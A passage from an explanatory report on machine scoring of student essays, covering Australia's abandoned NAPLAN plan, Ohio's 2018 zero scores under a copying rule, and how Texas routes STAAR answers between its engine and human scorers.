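ACARA also tested whether students could trick the engine. Its staff altered real essays to make 84 new ones, for example by repeating text, adding paragraphs on an unrelated topic, scattering punctuation or doubling the length with grammatical nonsense. They expected 46 of the changes to raise the score, 32 to lower it and 6 to make no difference. Human scorers and CRASE then scored the altered essays along with the originals.

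The engine raised the scores of 11 of the 46 essays designed to gain marks. A human scorer also raised the scores of 5 of those 11, which suggests that some of the changes were real improvements. The other 6 gained marks only from the engine. One successful trick was repeating paragraphs in a short, good essay, as students in West Virginia and Utah had done.

Lazendic and colleagues concluded that the most likely tricks would not usually earn undeserved marks. The study's design made that result easier to obtain, because some of the altered essays were in the training set and the engine had already been trained on their human scores. The study also counted a gain of up to four points in the total score as no change, because human scores often vary by that much. ACARA planned to flag essays with repeated text or similar features and have expert scorers review them.

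The researchers acknowledged other gaps in the study. The students knew they were not taking the real test and may have tried less hard, and there were too few essays to compare results for different groups of students. The study left out very remote schools for practical reasons. However, its human scorers were all experienced, while up to 30% of scorers in live NAPLAN scoring are new to the work, so CRASE was compared against a higher standard than it would have been in practice.

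### From double scoring to a 10% check

Ministers delayed the online test, so machine scoring did not begin in 2017, and ACARA then planned to begin in 2018. The 2017 preparations for double scoring cost about A$76,000, according to a written answer in the Senate Education and Employment Committee's *ACARA*.

RMIT ABC Fact Check's *Fact file* (2017) describes the plan. The CRASE engine would train on about 1,000 human-scored essays and would need retraining each year because the questions changed. In 2018, both the engine and a person would score every typed essay. If the two sets of scores were consistent, ACARA would recommend that ministers let the engine do most of the scoring. People would then score any essay the engine could not recognise, as well as 10% of essays as a check, which ACARA called "read-behinds".

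ACARA gave two accounts of how it would use the engine's scores in 2018. Education Today's *ACARA presses on with NAPLAN Online preparations* reported that a senior scorer would resolve any difference between the engine's score and the person's, so an engine's mistake could have led to a change in a student's result. But Stanley Rabinowitz, who led ACARA's assessment work, said that a person would mark every essay and that the computer would mark it again "as a comparison", as quoted in The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*. If the engine's score had served only for comparison, it would not have affected any student's result.

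Double scoring would not have produced faster results in 2018, since every essay still needed a human reader. ACARA acknowledged that it would also bring a "significant increase in costs", according to The Armidale Express (2017). The time savings depended on the later stage. Schools had until 2020 to move online, so the engine could not have scored essays from the whole country before then. The plan did not cover Year 3 students, who would keep writing on paper.

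### Perelman's report and ACARA's replies

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, the union for the state's public school teachers, commissioned a review from Les Perelman, the American critic behind the Babel Generator. *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017) covered only the 2015 evaluation because ACARA had not yet published its larger study. Perelman concluded that the evaluation could not justify any use of machine scoring in NAPLAN.

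Some of Perelman's objections were about the size and design of the evaluation. It had 339 test essays, or about 85 for each year level, though Perelman gives about 110 because of an arithmetic slip. ACARA used a convenience sample, made up of students it could easily get, and they all answered one persuasive question. NAPLAN itself had separate questions for older and younger students and sometimes asked for a story. Rabinowitz told RMIT ABC Fact Check that the evaluation had been a "proof of concept" and that the larger study was the real test. That study used twelve questions, four of them narrative, which answered most of this criticism. ACARA had collected the essays but not published the results, and Perelman had assumed that it never carried out the research it promised.

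Perelman's criticism of ACARA's account of earlier research was stronger. ACARA had written that in the 2012 American comparison, every engine agreed with people more closely than two people agreed with each other. Perelman showed that this was false for the MetaMetrics engine, one of the four ACARA used. On one set of essays, it gave the same score as a person 31% of the time, while two people gave the same score 64% of the time. Rabinowitz replied that an independent advisory group had found ACARA's evaluation "technically sound". The group's listed members included several outside professors, but also Goran Lazendic, an ACARA manager and the lead author of the larger study. Rabinowitz also pointed out, correctly, that Perelman and the union were known opponents of machine scoring, but this did not correct ACARA's error.

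Perelman mainly argued that an engine cannot judge ideas, audience or the logic of an argument, all of which NAPLAN is meant to measure. He quoted a 2010 paper in which developers from ETS and Pearson admitted this. ACARA replied with its results, which showed that engines matched human scores even for audience and ideas. Rabinowitz conceded that an engine does not understand an essay, but said it could mark "as if it understood".

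Perelman took those good results as a warning sign. The MetaMetrics engine had scored ideas well without considering the question, so it must have relied on other qualities that usually accompany good ideas, such as complex sentences. The larger study supports this reading, since CRASE's ten scores were more alike than a person's. Perelman had good reason to doubt that engines measured ideas, even though ACARA had good evidence that they could predict the score for ideas. The difference is harmless for most students, but it harms those who express original ideas in short, badly spelled sentences.

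ACARA did less to address fairness than any other objection. Perelman cited studies in which ETS's e-rater gave Mandarin speakers, especially those from mainland China, higher scores than people did, sometimes by close to 0.40 of a standard deviation. In some cases it also gave African-American students, particularly men, lower scores than people did. He suspected that faulty grammar checking was partly to blame. When he ran 5,000 words by the linguist Noam Chomsky through e-rater's grammar checker, it reported 62 errors, none of them real. This evidence came from a different engine and from other countries, so it did not show that CRASE would be unfair to any group of Australian students, but ACARA could not rule that out because neither of its studies compared groups.

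Perelman also argued that schools would teach whatever the engine scored highly, and that students would learn to write long, wordy essays full of obscure vocabulary. ACARA's test with 84 altered essays partly answered this by showing that crude tricks usually failed, but it did not examine the effect of years of teaching aimed at the engine. ACARA had promised in 2015 to study how machine marking would affect teaching, but none of the three studies in its later report did so.

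He also complained about secrecy. ACARA had let each company present its results in its own way, which made the engines hard to compare. It published the technical report behind the evaluation only in October 2017, after RMIT ABC Fact Check asked about it. The features that CRASE measures remained a commercial secret.

Perelman wanted ACARA to settle these matters before using machine scoring at all, even for double scoring. This is hard to reconcile with his call for large studies of real Australian essays, since a year of double scoring would have provided such a study. He could have asked instead for a trial in which the engine's scores had no effect on results.

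### Objections to the idea itself

Better evidence would not have satisfied the unions. The NSW Teachers Federation's *Protect Kids from Robots and Canberra Bureaucrats* called any degree of machine scoring "simply wrong", even alongside a human marker. The Independent Education Union, which represents staff in non-government schools, published a joint statement opposing machine scoring even in a trial.

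Rob Stokes, the education minister of New South Wales, took a similar position in December. He told The Border Mail (2017) that it was "preposterous" to suggest that machines could mark better than people. He had no objection to computers scoring multiple-choice questions, but he called extending machine marking beyond those questions an attack on the teaching profession. He considered writing too personal for a machine to mark, and he argued that teachers learn from marking.

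These statements mix claims about accuracy with claims about what writing is for. ACARA had the better evidence on whether machines mark as accurately as people, at least for ordinary essays and total scores. Some of its supporters greatly overstated this evidence. John Hattie, an education professor at the University of Melbourne, told RMIT ABC Fact Check that computers were five to six times more accurate than people, while ACARA's own studies found them about equal.

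Other objections would apply even if the engine's scores matched human markers' scores perfectly. Perelman and others held that writing is communication, and that a student who writes for a machine has no reader to inform or persuade. Kai Riemer, a professor at the University of Sydney, told the fact-checkers that an algorithm should not judge writing if its purpose is to convey meaning to an audience. A supporter of machine scoring can reply that a national test exists to measure writing and that students have real readers in class, but that reply also depends on a view about purpose.

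Stokes's point about teachers learning from marking is partly factual. Human scoring gives teachers long practice with the rubric, and a school loses that benefit if the engine takes over. However, only teachers who work as NAPLAN scorers get this practice, and their students wait months for results. ACARA did not weigh the benefit against the delay in its studies.

People often raised the fear that students would write for the machine along with the argument about readers, but this fear is also a factual claim. Researchers could have tested it by comparing how students wrote before and after machine scoring began. Robyn Cox, president of the Primary English Teaching Association Australia, who did not oppose artificial intelligence in education, told The Armidale Express that publishers would soon sell books to prepare children for "the writing task that a computer wants to see".

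*Of course teachers fear robo-marking*, from the Centre for Independent Studies, a Sydney think tank, questioned the unions' motives. It mocked the Federation for denying that computers could mark children's writing when they could already fly planes and diagnose lung cancer. Success in those tasks is weak evidence that computers can mark essays, because even trained people often disagree about the right mark. Simon Knight, a lecturer at the University of Technology Sydney, took a middle position with the fact-checkers. He thought machine scoring was probably workable for NAPLAN, but he wanted people to stay involved and thought it would be better used to help students learn to write.

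### The ministers change their minds

The ministers first agreed in principle to double scoring at a meeting in Adelaide on 15 September 2017. According to the Education Council's *Communiqué* (2017), a scoring engine and a person would both score every essay written online in 2018. The ministers asked for a detailed proposal on costs and funding by December.

Opposition grew over the next three months. The Federation released Perelman's report in October, and Stokes publicly opposed the plan just before the December meeting. Stokes said the issue provoked a "strong, visceral reaction" across school sectors and unions.

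At that meeting the ministers decided against machine scoring. They issued no communiqué, and the public learned of the decision only in late January 2018, from a statement by the council's chair, Susan Close of South Australia. According to the statement, reproduced in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now*, the council had determined that "automated essay scoring will not be used" for NAPLAN writing, and any future change would depend on further research and a new council decision.

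ACARA still called machine scoring potentially viable and said the decision was meant to "allay" concerns, according to iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*. Close's statement did not say the engine was inaccurate. The ministers had asked for the cost of double scoring and may have considered it too, but neither statement gave it as a reason. ACARA's larger study came out the same month, too late for the public debate. Rabinowitz had expected to release it in November.

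The refusal also ended the double-scoring trial, and with it the best chance to settle the factual questions. According to Perelman, in *Reports and media coverage*, about 20% of students took the online test in 2018. If those students wrote a fifth of the 900,000 essays, and a quarter of that fifth were Year 3 essays on paper, the trial would have covered roughly 135,000 essays. That is more than ten times the number in ACARA's larger study, and students would have written them for a test that counted. ACARA could have compared the engine's scores with human markers' scores for boys and girls, city and country schools, or students with different home languages, and looked for more of the rare essays that deserved top scores.

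The trial could not have resolved the objections about purpose or detected changes in teaching, which would have taken years to appear. But it was the largest piece of research anyone had planned, and the ministers cancelled it at the same meeting where they made further research a condition of reopening the question.

### NAPLAN writing since the refusal

People still score NAPLAN writing, and the 2017 decision appears to stand. According to Pearson's *NAPLAN Marking FAQ Page*, new scorers must pass a screening and complete an online writing course before training for live scoring. Students in Years 5, 7 and 9 now type their essays, while Year 3 students write on paper, according to ACARA's *NAPLAN*.

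Schools still wait months for writing results, a delay that machine scoring was supposed to remove. Students took the 2026 tests in March, and ACARA (2026) promised schools preliminary results by the end of April for everything except writing, "which takes longer to mark". Writing results were due from June. The wait was also about three months in 2017, before the ministers rejected the engine. *2026 NAPLAN Tests Begin for Years 3, 5, 7 and 9* (Clare, 2026) lists moving the test from May to March among the reforms of 2023. The move gave teachers their results earlier in the school year but did not speed up scoring.

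Interest in machine scoring continued after the plan was rejected. A July 2022 workshop on a trial of the technology resulted in a white paper, *Automated Essay Scoring in Australian Schools*. New Zealand has used machine scoring alongside human markers in a national literacy test since 2025, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

Australian ministers have instead reopened the question of whether students should type their essays. The Nightly's *Parents told to interpret NAPLAN writing results with care* (2026) reported that connection problems disrupted the 2026 writing test and that ACARA attached a warning to the results for Years 5, 7 and 9. In August, Jason Clare, the federal education minister, said that ministers were considering a return to pen and paper for those year levels, according to The Educator's *Australia rethinks classroom screen time as scores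 slide*. By November they were debating the change for Year 5 by 2028, according to 4BC's *NAPLAN U-Turn*. A return to handwriting would make machine scoring harder to introduce, because people or software would first have to convert the essays to typed text.

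## Ohio's zero scores in 2018

### The switch to an engine

Ohio schools complained about the scores on the first student essays that the state gave to an engine. Third graders wrote the essays in fall 2017, and an unusually high number got a zero. By contrast, Utah's engine scored essays for years without a large public dispute, and Australia cancelled its plan before an engine had scored a live test.

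Ohio had used machine scoring for some newer types of question since 2015, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). By spring 2018 it had moved all its state tests to machine scoring, with the American Institutes for Research (AIR) as its contractor. Paolo DeMaria, the state superintendent, told the state board of education that machine scoring was meant to be efficient and accurate and would save money in the long run. Curmudgucation's *OH* (2018), a blog post by a critic of testing, relays these remarks from a Cleveland news report.

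An official in the department's curriculum and assessment office gave a more specific reason, calling machine scoring "the only way to get to adaptive testing". An adaptive test chooses questions based on how the student did on earlier ones, so there is no time to wait for a human scorer. The official's statement comes from a letter of protest by English teachers, which *Ohio English Teachers Protest Computer Graded Tests* (Ravitch, 2018) reprinted.

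*Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process* describes AIR's preparation of the engine, which was fairly careful. The student answers came from trial questions, which the state mixed into live tests without counting them towards anyone's score. Ohio educators chose examples at every score, and Data Recognition Corporation, which ran the human scoring, used these to train its scorers. AIR then trained and tested the engine on the 2,500 answers that people had scored twice.

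These steps help an engine predict the score of an ordinary essay. The complaints in 2018 were about essays that the state treated as unscorable.

### Which answers people read

During live testing, people also scored the first 500 answers and 25% of answers throughout the testing period. This fits DeMaria's statement to the board that computers alone graded about 75% of tests. Around 130,000 third graders took the reading test each year, according to *District Officials Say State Standards May Unfairly Hold 3rd Graders Back* (Chow, 2017). If each of them wrote one essay, a 25% check would cover more than 30,000 essays. By comparison, West Virginia's vendor checked 5%, and Australia planned to check 10%.

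A check of that size could measure agreement very precisely if the state chose the answers at random. Ohio's guide does not explain how the state chose them, which score counted if the person and the engine disagreed, or how often they agreed. The first 500 answers were certainly not a random sample, because they came from the schools that tested earliest.

According to *Ohio's State Tests*, the Ohio Department of Education's March 2018 explanation of zero scores, human scorers also read two kinds of state test answers that the engine couldn't score. The engine had one code for answers made up mainly of unusual words and another for answers that seemed to need a condition code when it couldn't identify which one.

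The code for copied text was not one of the two, so the engine could give an answer a zero for copying without anyone reading it, unless the answer was selected for checking. Utah's engine had almost the same limit, flagging answers that were at least 70% copied, but the state promised in a handout for schools that a person would score a flagged answer before the student lost the marks.

### The third-grade complaints

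Shannon Gilchrist reported on the zeros in the Columbus Dispatch in February 2018. Jacobs (2018) summarises and quotes the report in *More states rely on robo-graders for essay tests*, which says the number of students with a zero on the writing portion "soared". That could mean hundreds of extra zeros or many thousands, and the state's explanation gave no count for any district.

Machelle Kline, the chief accountability officer of Columbus schools, looked into the zeros and learned that the engine treated wording copied from the question as plagiarism, although teachers often tell children to start an answer that way. A teacher made the same complaint in *This Does Not Compute*, from the Ohio Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, and explained that restating the question helps students guide their writing.

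Jon Cohen, who ran AIR's assessment work and had urged caution about scoring engines in 2012, said instead that students often copied much of the reading passage, which left the engine little original writing to score. Both accounts could be true, because the state counted text copied from either place.

The zeros mattered because the third-grade English test could decide whether a child moved up to fourth grade. Under Ohio's Third Grade Reading Guarantee, a child in 2017-2018 needed an exemption or a score of at least 672 on a scale from 545 to 863 (Ohio Department of Education, *Understanding Ohio's State Tests Score Reports 2017-2018*, 2017). Reading and writing counted towards the same score, and the essay was worth up to 10 points before conversion to the scale. A child who read well enough to be promoted could therefore fall below 672 because of a zero for copying.

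A zero in the fall was not final, because children took the test again in spring and schools could also offer it in summer. But a child who had learned to answer by restating the question and copying from the passage would probably do the same in spring unless someone explained what had gone wrong.

The reported jump is uncertain because fall 2017 was also the first time the state's online reports showed schools how students did on each English question. Some schools may have noticed zeros that they could not easily have seen a year earlier. But distrust of computers is a poor explanation for the complaints because, according to Curmudgucation, the state had not announced the switch, and it came to light only after people noticed irregular scores.

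The year's overall results show no sign that the engine lowered English scores in general. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, found that the share of third graders who were proficient in English fell by 2 percentage points in 2018. Their mathematics rate fell by 3 points, however, and English rates rose in every grade from 4 to 8 that spring, when the state finished moving its tests to machine scoring. These rates count students who reached 700, the proficient level, so they could miss harm to weaker students near 672.

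### The original-writing rule

In its March 2018 explanation, the department listed seven reasons for a zero: the answer was blank, unreadable, repetitive, off topic, in another language, shorter than 11 words or too heavily copied. The department called these answers "not scorable" and distinguished their zeros from "earned" ones. The student got no points either way, except that an off-topic answer could still earn points for conventions such as spelling and punctuation.

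The copying code was for answers that took much of their text from the question or the passage and had "little to no original writing". The department wrote that, as a rule, at least 30% of an answer had to be the student's own. It did not explain how the engine calculated the percentage. The example below assumes that the engine counted words and treated a sentence as copied if the same words appeared in the question or the passage.

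Suppose a third grader reads a passage about beavers and answers the question "How do beavers change the places where they live?"

| The child's answer | Source of the words | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Beavers change the places where they live. | Question | 7 |
| They cut down trees with their sharp front teeth. | Passage | 9 |
| They use the branches to build a dam across a stream. | Passage | 11 |
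| The dam makes the water spread out into a pond. | Passage | 10 |
| This is good because ducks and frogs can live in the pond too. | Child | 13 |

Of the answer's 50 words, 37 are copied and 13 are the child's own. That makes the answer 26% original, so it gets a zero.

If the child had left out the first sentence, the answer would have had 43 words and an original share of 13 ÷ 43, or 30.2%, and the engine would have scored it. The opening that teachers recommend made the answer no worse, but it lowered the original share enough to produce a zero. The engine would also have scored the answer if the child had added three more original words, since 16 ÷ 53 is 30.2%.

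Restating this question could not have caused the zero unless the child also copied from the passage. An answer needed at least 11 words, and if 7 of them came from the question, the other 4 would make up 36%, which is above the required 30%. With a longer question, a child who repeated 20 words of it would need 9 original words to reach 30%, which is a lot for some eight-year-olds. Kline's explanation therefore fits very short answers to long questions, but Cohen's probably fits more of the zeros.

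The rule was also hard to reconcile with the scoring rubric. The teacher who wrote for the union pointed out that four of the ten points on the high school essay were for evidence and elaboration, and that the rubric asked for precise references to the sources. Students had to draw heavily on the passage without copying too much of it. A 70% limit leaves plenty of room for quotation in a long essay, but a third grader who writes five sentences of similar length can copy at most three.

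### Would a person have given the same zero?

The best evidence in the engine's favour comes from schools' requests for human checks. According to Curmudgucation, the state reported that of about a thousand tests submitted, only one was "rescored". This probably means that only one score changed, because the union's teacher also wrote that human regrading had changed few scores. Schools would have sent in the results they found most suspicious. If the engine had misapplied the state's rules in even 2% of those cases, about 20 scores should have changed.

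So the engine was probably following the rules as the state's human scorers understood them. This doesn't show that the rules were good, because a human scorer who must give a zero for copying will agree with an engine that applies the same rule. The 25% check had the same limitation. The union's teacher wondered whether the state was "training humans to grade like computers".

If human scorers had always treated copying this way, the switch to an engine should not have increased the number of zeros so sharply. Part of the increase may have come from the new reports, but human scorers had probably also been more lenient before 2017. A person reading the beaver answer would not count words, and could not easily tell 26% original writing from 30%. They would notice that the child had understood the passage well enough to think of the ducks and frogs, and might well give the answer a point or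 two. The department's wording allowed this, since 13 original words out of 50 is more than "little to no" original writing.

There was a good reason to be strict, though, because a machine-scored test needs some defence against copying more than a human-scored one does. Professional authors write the reading passages, so copied sentences have correct grammar, good spelling and relevant vocabulary. An engine that measures those features could give a high score to an answer the student had copied. Students in Utah had already padded their essays with long quotations.

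The state could have kept that defence and still avoided much of the trouble by telling teachers about the 30% limit before the test and sending answers near the limit to a person. Only one score in a thousand changed, which suggests that borderline answers were rare or that scorers also applied the limit strictly to them. If such answers were rare, reading them would have taken little work. The state's main failure was letting children lose up to ten points under a limit their teachers had not heard of.

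### The state's response

The department kept machine scoring, but in March 2018 it published its account of the zeros and updated its guide to how the engine was trained and checked. James Shephard, a recently appointed board member, thought the objections lacked perspective when society was "on the cusp of self-driving vehicles". His argument was much like the Australian think tank's about planes and cancer diagnosis, and it has the same weakness.

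Gregory Cizek, an academic who had presented machine scoring to the board, defended it in the Sidney Daily News in June 2018 as highly accurate, quick and much cheaper for taxpayers. He was answering Tom Dunn, a local school superintendent, who replied in the same paper that his real objection was to the state's use of test scores to judge schools. Neither man's argument depended on the third-grade zeros.

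The Ohio Administrative Code's *Scoring and reporting tests* (2018), which took effect that October, lets a school request a rescore within 30 days of receiving results if it believes the score does not reflect the student's work in class or on other tests. Parents cannot file the request. The person who rescores the answer does not see the original score or condition code. If the two scores match, the original stands. Otherwise, a second person reviews both and makes the final decision.

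This is a sound way to find out whether the engine misapplied a rule, because the first reader has no score to defer to. It is less useful to a school that wants to know why a child got a zero. Nobody at the school may examine the student's test document until 1 July after the school year. By then the deadline for appealing fall results has long passed, so the school has to decide whether to appeal without reading the answer.

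The contractor can also charge the district up to $25 for each score that does not change. A batch like the one in early 2018, with 999 of 1,000 scores unchanged, could cost districts up to $24,975. The fee discourages hopeless requests, but it makes a district less likely to check whether a pattern of zeros is wrong. The state could have studied such a pattern itself by having people score a random sample of the zeros without the 30% limit.

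Some teachers began to prepare students for the engine. Westerville City Schools, near Columbus, produced a guide in consultation with the department. The guide warned that students writing for a computer could not assume it would "know" what they meant. The union's teacher described telling a student that the computer would probably take off marks for a sentence fragment, even though the fragment worked as part of the student's style.

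Australian critics had predicted this kind of teaching, and it appeared in Ohio within about a year. These are only a few examples, and not all such advice is bad for students. Telling children to copy less and explain more in their own words would be good advice even if a person scored their essays.

The Westerville guide led English teachers at Shaker Heights High School to write to DeMaria in September 2018. They said it was humiliating for students to hear that a machine would read their work, and offered to score the essays themselves at no extra cost. Their offer would have given students a reader who knew the subject, but teachers would have been scoring tests that the state used to judge their own schools. The scoring would also have added to their workload. A teacher who commented on Ravitch's post had done similar unpaid scoring at two schools and called the extra work "a killer".

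### Ohio's writing tests in 2026

Ohio still scores its writing tests by machine, and the procedure has hardly changed since 2018. In the January 2026 edition of *Ohio's Machine-Scoring Process*, the contractor is Cambium instead of AIR, but the 2,500 double-scored answers, the check on the first 500 live answers and the 25% check are the same. According to Potkalitsky's *If Testing Companies Use AI to Grade, Why Can't We?*, Cambium's engine, Autoscore, combines features chosen by experts with latent semantic analysis. This technology is older and more limited than the chatbots that teachers now tend to think of as AI.

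The 30% rule is also still in force. The department's current guide includes a question from a teacher who tells students to copy the prompt so that they answer every part of it. In reply, the department repeats that limited copying is allowed and that at least 30% of the answer should be original. It adds that copying occurs in every grade but that students should be less inclined to do it as they get older, which suggests that the rule affects the youngest students most.

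More recent criticism is about how the engine scores ordinary essays. In 2025, twelve eighth graders at West Clermont Middle School, near Cincinnati, argued that the engine gave them low scores because it did not recognise creativity or personality. Aponte reported in *Ohio 8th graders find, fix flaw in state testing essay grading* that they spent nine months trying to imitate the state's engine and build a better one, and presented their work to Adam Bird, a state representative. One student said that their version had "far more leniency". A more lenient engine would give higher scores, but the students would need to compare both engines with human scorers on the same essays to show that theirs was more accurate.

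## How Texas divides scoring between its engine and human scorers

### Why Texas changed

Texas turned to machine scoring after redesigning its STAAR tests to include far more writing. Until 2022, students wrote essays only in grades 4 and 7 and in high school English I and II, and no test had short written answers. Since spring 2023, every reading and language arts test has had an essay and one or two short answers, and the science and social studies tests have had short answers too. State officials say there are now six to seven times as many written answers.

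The essays also changed from writing on a free-standing topic to writing about a passage, using evidence from it. According to the Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025*, the new rubric allows a zero for a genuine attempt, whereas the old one reserved zeros for blank or unscorable answers. People still scored everything in spring 2023, so these changes came before the engine.

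The Texas Tribune reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, saving $15 million to $20 million a year. The Texas Education Agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had cut almost 10,000 of its roughly 15,000 scorers, for a net saving of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024. The two counts of scorers may cover different sets of tests, but both show a cut of about two-thirds. The agency's lower saving probably subtracts the cost of the engine. The engine alone scored about 7 million reading and writing answers in spring 2024, so a saving of $9.8 million comes to no more than $1.40 per answer.

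The state still gives the same reasons for machine scoring. The agency estimates that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost $15 million to $20 million more a year and delay results, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026).

Cost is only part of the argument for the engine, because Texas could also have saved money by asking for less writing. Utah, for example, cut its writing test to two grades in 2019. Jose Rios, who directed student assessment in Texas, told the Tribune that the agency wanted to keep as many open-ended questions as it could. The case for machine scoring is stronger if the alternative was no essay than if it was an essay scored by a person.

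### From a teacher-scored pilot to hybrid scoring

Texas had earlier tried a writing assessment that relied on teachers, the Texas Writing Pilot, which began in 2016–17 with 37 teachers and 1,707 students in seven districts (Texas Education Agency, 2017). Students built portfolios of their writing. Their own teacher scored the work, a second scorer read it without seeing the first score, and the state and ETS scored a sample (Texas Education Agency, 2018). The agency reported that students were more engaged. But two people had to score every student's work, which would have made the pilot expensive to run statewide.

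Agency officials raised the idea of machine scoring with a Texas House committee in August 2022. The agency then tested it on answers from the spring 2023 tests that people had already scored. ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for schools, describes the machine's reliability as comparable to that of human scorers in *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*.

Cambium, which supplies the engine, and the agency also used the spring 2023 study to choose the condition codes, their thresholds and the rules for routing answers to people. Based on the same study, the state's technical advisers recommended retraining the engine during each test.

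The state announced the change in September 2023 and first used hybrid scoring that December, when most test-takers were repeating the test after a low score. The first main spring tests with hybrid scoring ran from 7 to 19 April 2024. Districts could not have read the study before the December tests, but the agency had posted it by 20 March, before the spring tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Hybrid Scoring Resources Available* (2024). Some educators told the Tribune that the decision had surprised them.

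### How the engine learns each question

Training the engine on one question does not prepare it to score another, so Cambium has to train it separately on each. The state gathers about 3,000 answers to a question in a field test, which does not affect students' results, and people score each answer twice. Cambium uses 70% of the answers to train the scoring models and 15% to set how the models' results are combined. It tests the engine on the remaining 15%, or about 450 answers.

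The eight essay questions used in spring 2024 were field-tested in 2022, before the new essay became part of the real test. Teachers had less reason then to prepare students for it, so an engine trained only on the 2022 answers might have scored the 2024 essays inaccurately.

Cambium trains two models for each short-answer question and four for each essay question, two to score the ideas trait and two to score conventions. The 24 reading and writing questions of spring 2024 therefore needed 64 models, half of them for the essays.

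Each pair of essay models imitates the state's human scoring, in which two people score an essay and the state adds their scores. One model learns to predict the first reader's score and the other the second reader's. The Texas Education Agency says two models combined usually work better than one, especially if they differ. These two may not differ much, because both learn from the same essays, and if the first and second readers come from one pool of scorers, their scores won't differ in any consistent way.

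Each model gives a probability to every possible score. On the conventions trait, for example, one reader can give 0, 1 or 2, so the sum of two readers' scores runs from 0 to 4. For one essay, model 1 might give scores of 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and model 2 might give them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. To find the probability of a sum, the engine multiplies the two models' probabilities for each pair of scores that produces it, then adds the products.

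| Sum | Pairs of scores | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, 1 and 0 | 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 2 and 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.05 | 0.335 |
| 3 | 1 and 2, 2 and 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.45 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.150 |

The most likely sum is 3, so the student gets 3 out of 4 for conventions. The engine does the same for ideas, where the sum ranges from 0 to 6, and adds the two results for a total out of 10.

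In this example, adding each model's most likely score, 1 and 2, would also have given 3. The two methods can disagree when each model's probabilities are close together. If both models gave probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for scores of 0, 1 and 2, adding the most likely scores would give 0. But the most likely sum would be 2, with a probability of 0.33, against 0.16 for a sum of 0.

The 3 in the table is the most likely score, but its probability is only 0.435, so by the engine's estimate two human readers would produce a different total more than half the time. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the two models' predictions are independent, although both models learned from the same essays and may well make the same mistakes.

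The two models for short answers are trained on the final human score, since short answers have no summed score to predict. An additional statistical formula combines the two models' predictions into one.

### Codes that bring an automatic zero

The engine also checks every answer for nine conditions. Six result in a zero without human review, and the other three send the answer to an expert scorer.

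| What the engine detects | What follows |
|---|---|
| No text | Zero |
| Only a refusal, such as "I don't know", or only symbols | Zero |
| More than 30 characters, mostly in Spanish | Zero |
| Too few words (in an essay, fewer than nine) | Zero |
| Mostly the same text repeated | Zero |
| An essay copied mostly from the passage or question | Zero |
| Too many words that did not appear in the training answers | Expert scorer |
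| Unusual scores, such as a very short essay with more than the minimum | Expert scorer |
| A pattern suggesting that a person would give the answer a condition code | Expert scorer |

As in Ohio, the engine can give a zero for copying without anyone reading the answer. The Texas Education Agency says the engine measures copying by the percentage of an essay's characters that appear in the passage.

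Some of these zeros, such as those for blank answers, need no human judgement. Copied or repetitive answers are harder to judge, since a student may have added a sentence or two that deserves a point. The agreement figures from the human checks do not show whether these zeros are correct, because the agency calculates the figures after removing answers with condition codes. A family that doubts one of these zeros has to ask for a rescore.

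The Texas Education Agency told districts in a letter dated 1 March 2024, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses*, that very short, copied and repetitive answers went to trained scorers. Kelly Kovacs, chief academic officer of a district near San Antonio, gave her school board a similar account, according to the San Antonio Report. Yet the agency's study of the April 2024 tests lists these kinds of answers among those that receive a zero without being read by a person. The letter was about the December tests, so the state may have changed the rule before April. If so, it should have told the districts, because the change removed a safeguard it had just described to them.

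Only people score the written answers on the Spanish version of STAAR. On the English version, the engine gives a zero to an answer written mostly in Spanish. If an answer is in English with some Spanish words, the state expects the check for unfamiliar words to send it to a person.

### Answers that go to people

About 10% of answers go to human scorers as the random check sample.

Answers with any of the last three codes in the table go to experts instead of the ordinary scorers. For the unfamiliar-words code, the engine calculates the share of the answer's letters that belong to words in its training data. A low share may be due to slang, another language or heavy misspelling. Chris Rozunick, who ran test development for the state, told the Tribune that the system "does not penalize students who answer differently". The check offers some protection to students who use unusual words, but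 it would not detect an unusual argument written in everyday words.

The remaining answers go to human scorers because the engine's score has a low confidence value. Cambium builds the confidence model from the test answers it kept back. It codes each answer as 1 if the engine's score matched the final human score and 0 if it did not. It then uses probit regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to predict a match from patterns in the probabilities that the scoring models produce. A new answer gets a low confidence value if its probabilities resemble those of past mismatches.

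The engine scores each essay on two traits, ideas and conventions, and has a confidence value for each. It puts both values on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds them. High confidence in one trait's score can therefore offset low confidence in the other. An essay with −1.5 for ideas and +1.5 for conventions gets a total of 0, which is average, even though the engine's score for ideas may well be wrong.

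The engine then ranks the total against those of other answers to the same question, and an answer below the 10th percentile goes to a person. Because this is a ranking, the rule sends about a tenth of answers to people however well the engine does. A perfect confidence model could catch every mismatch if the engine matches human scorers on 90% of answers to a question, but if it matches them on only 55%, at least 35% of answers would keep a score that a person would not have given. New Jersey groups answers by their measured agreement with human scorers, so it can send more answers to people when a question proves difficult.

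Human scorers do not see the engine's score, and theirs becomes the score of record. Two people read each essay sent to them. One person normally reads each short answer, a second person reads a quarter of them, and an expert settles any difference. Human scorers also have their own condition codes, such as those for answers that are off topic or lack original writing. A supervisor who rereads an answer as a quality check can replace the score again.

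### Retraining the engine during the test

The engine's first scores are provisional. Once enough human scores have come back from the random check sample, Cambium retrains the engine on them and rescores every answer. Retraining is meant to match the engine to how students wrote and people scored on the current test, rather than on a field test one or two years old. The state does this even for questions on which the first version performed well.

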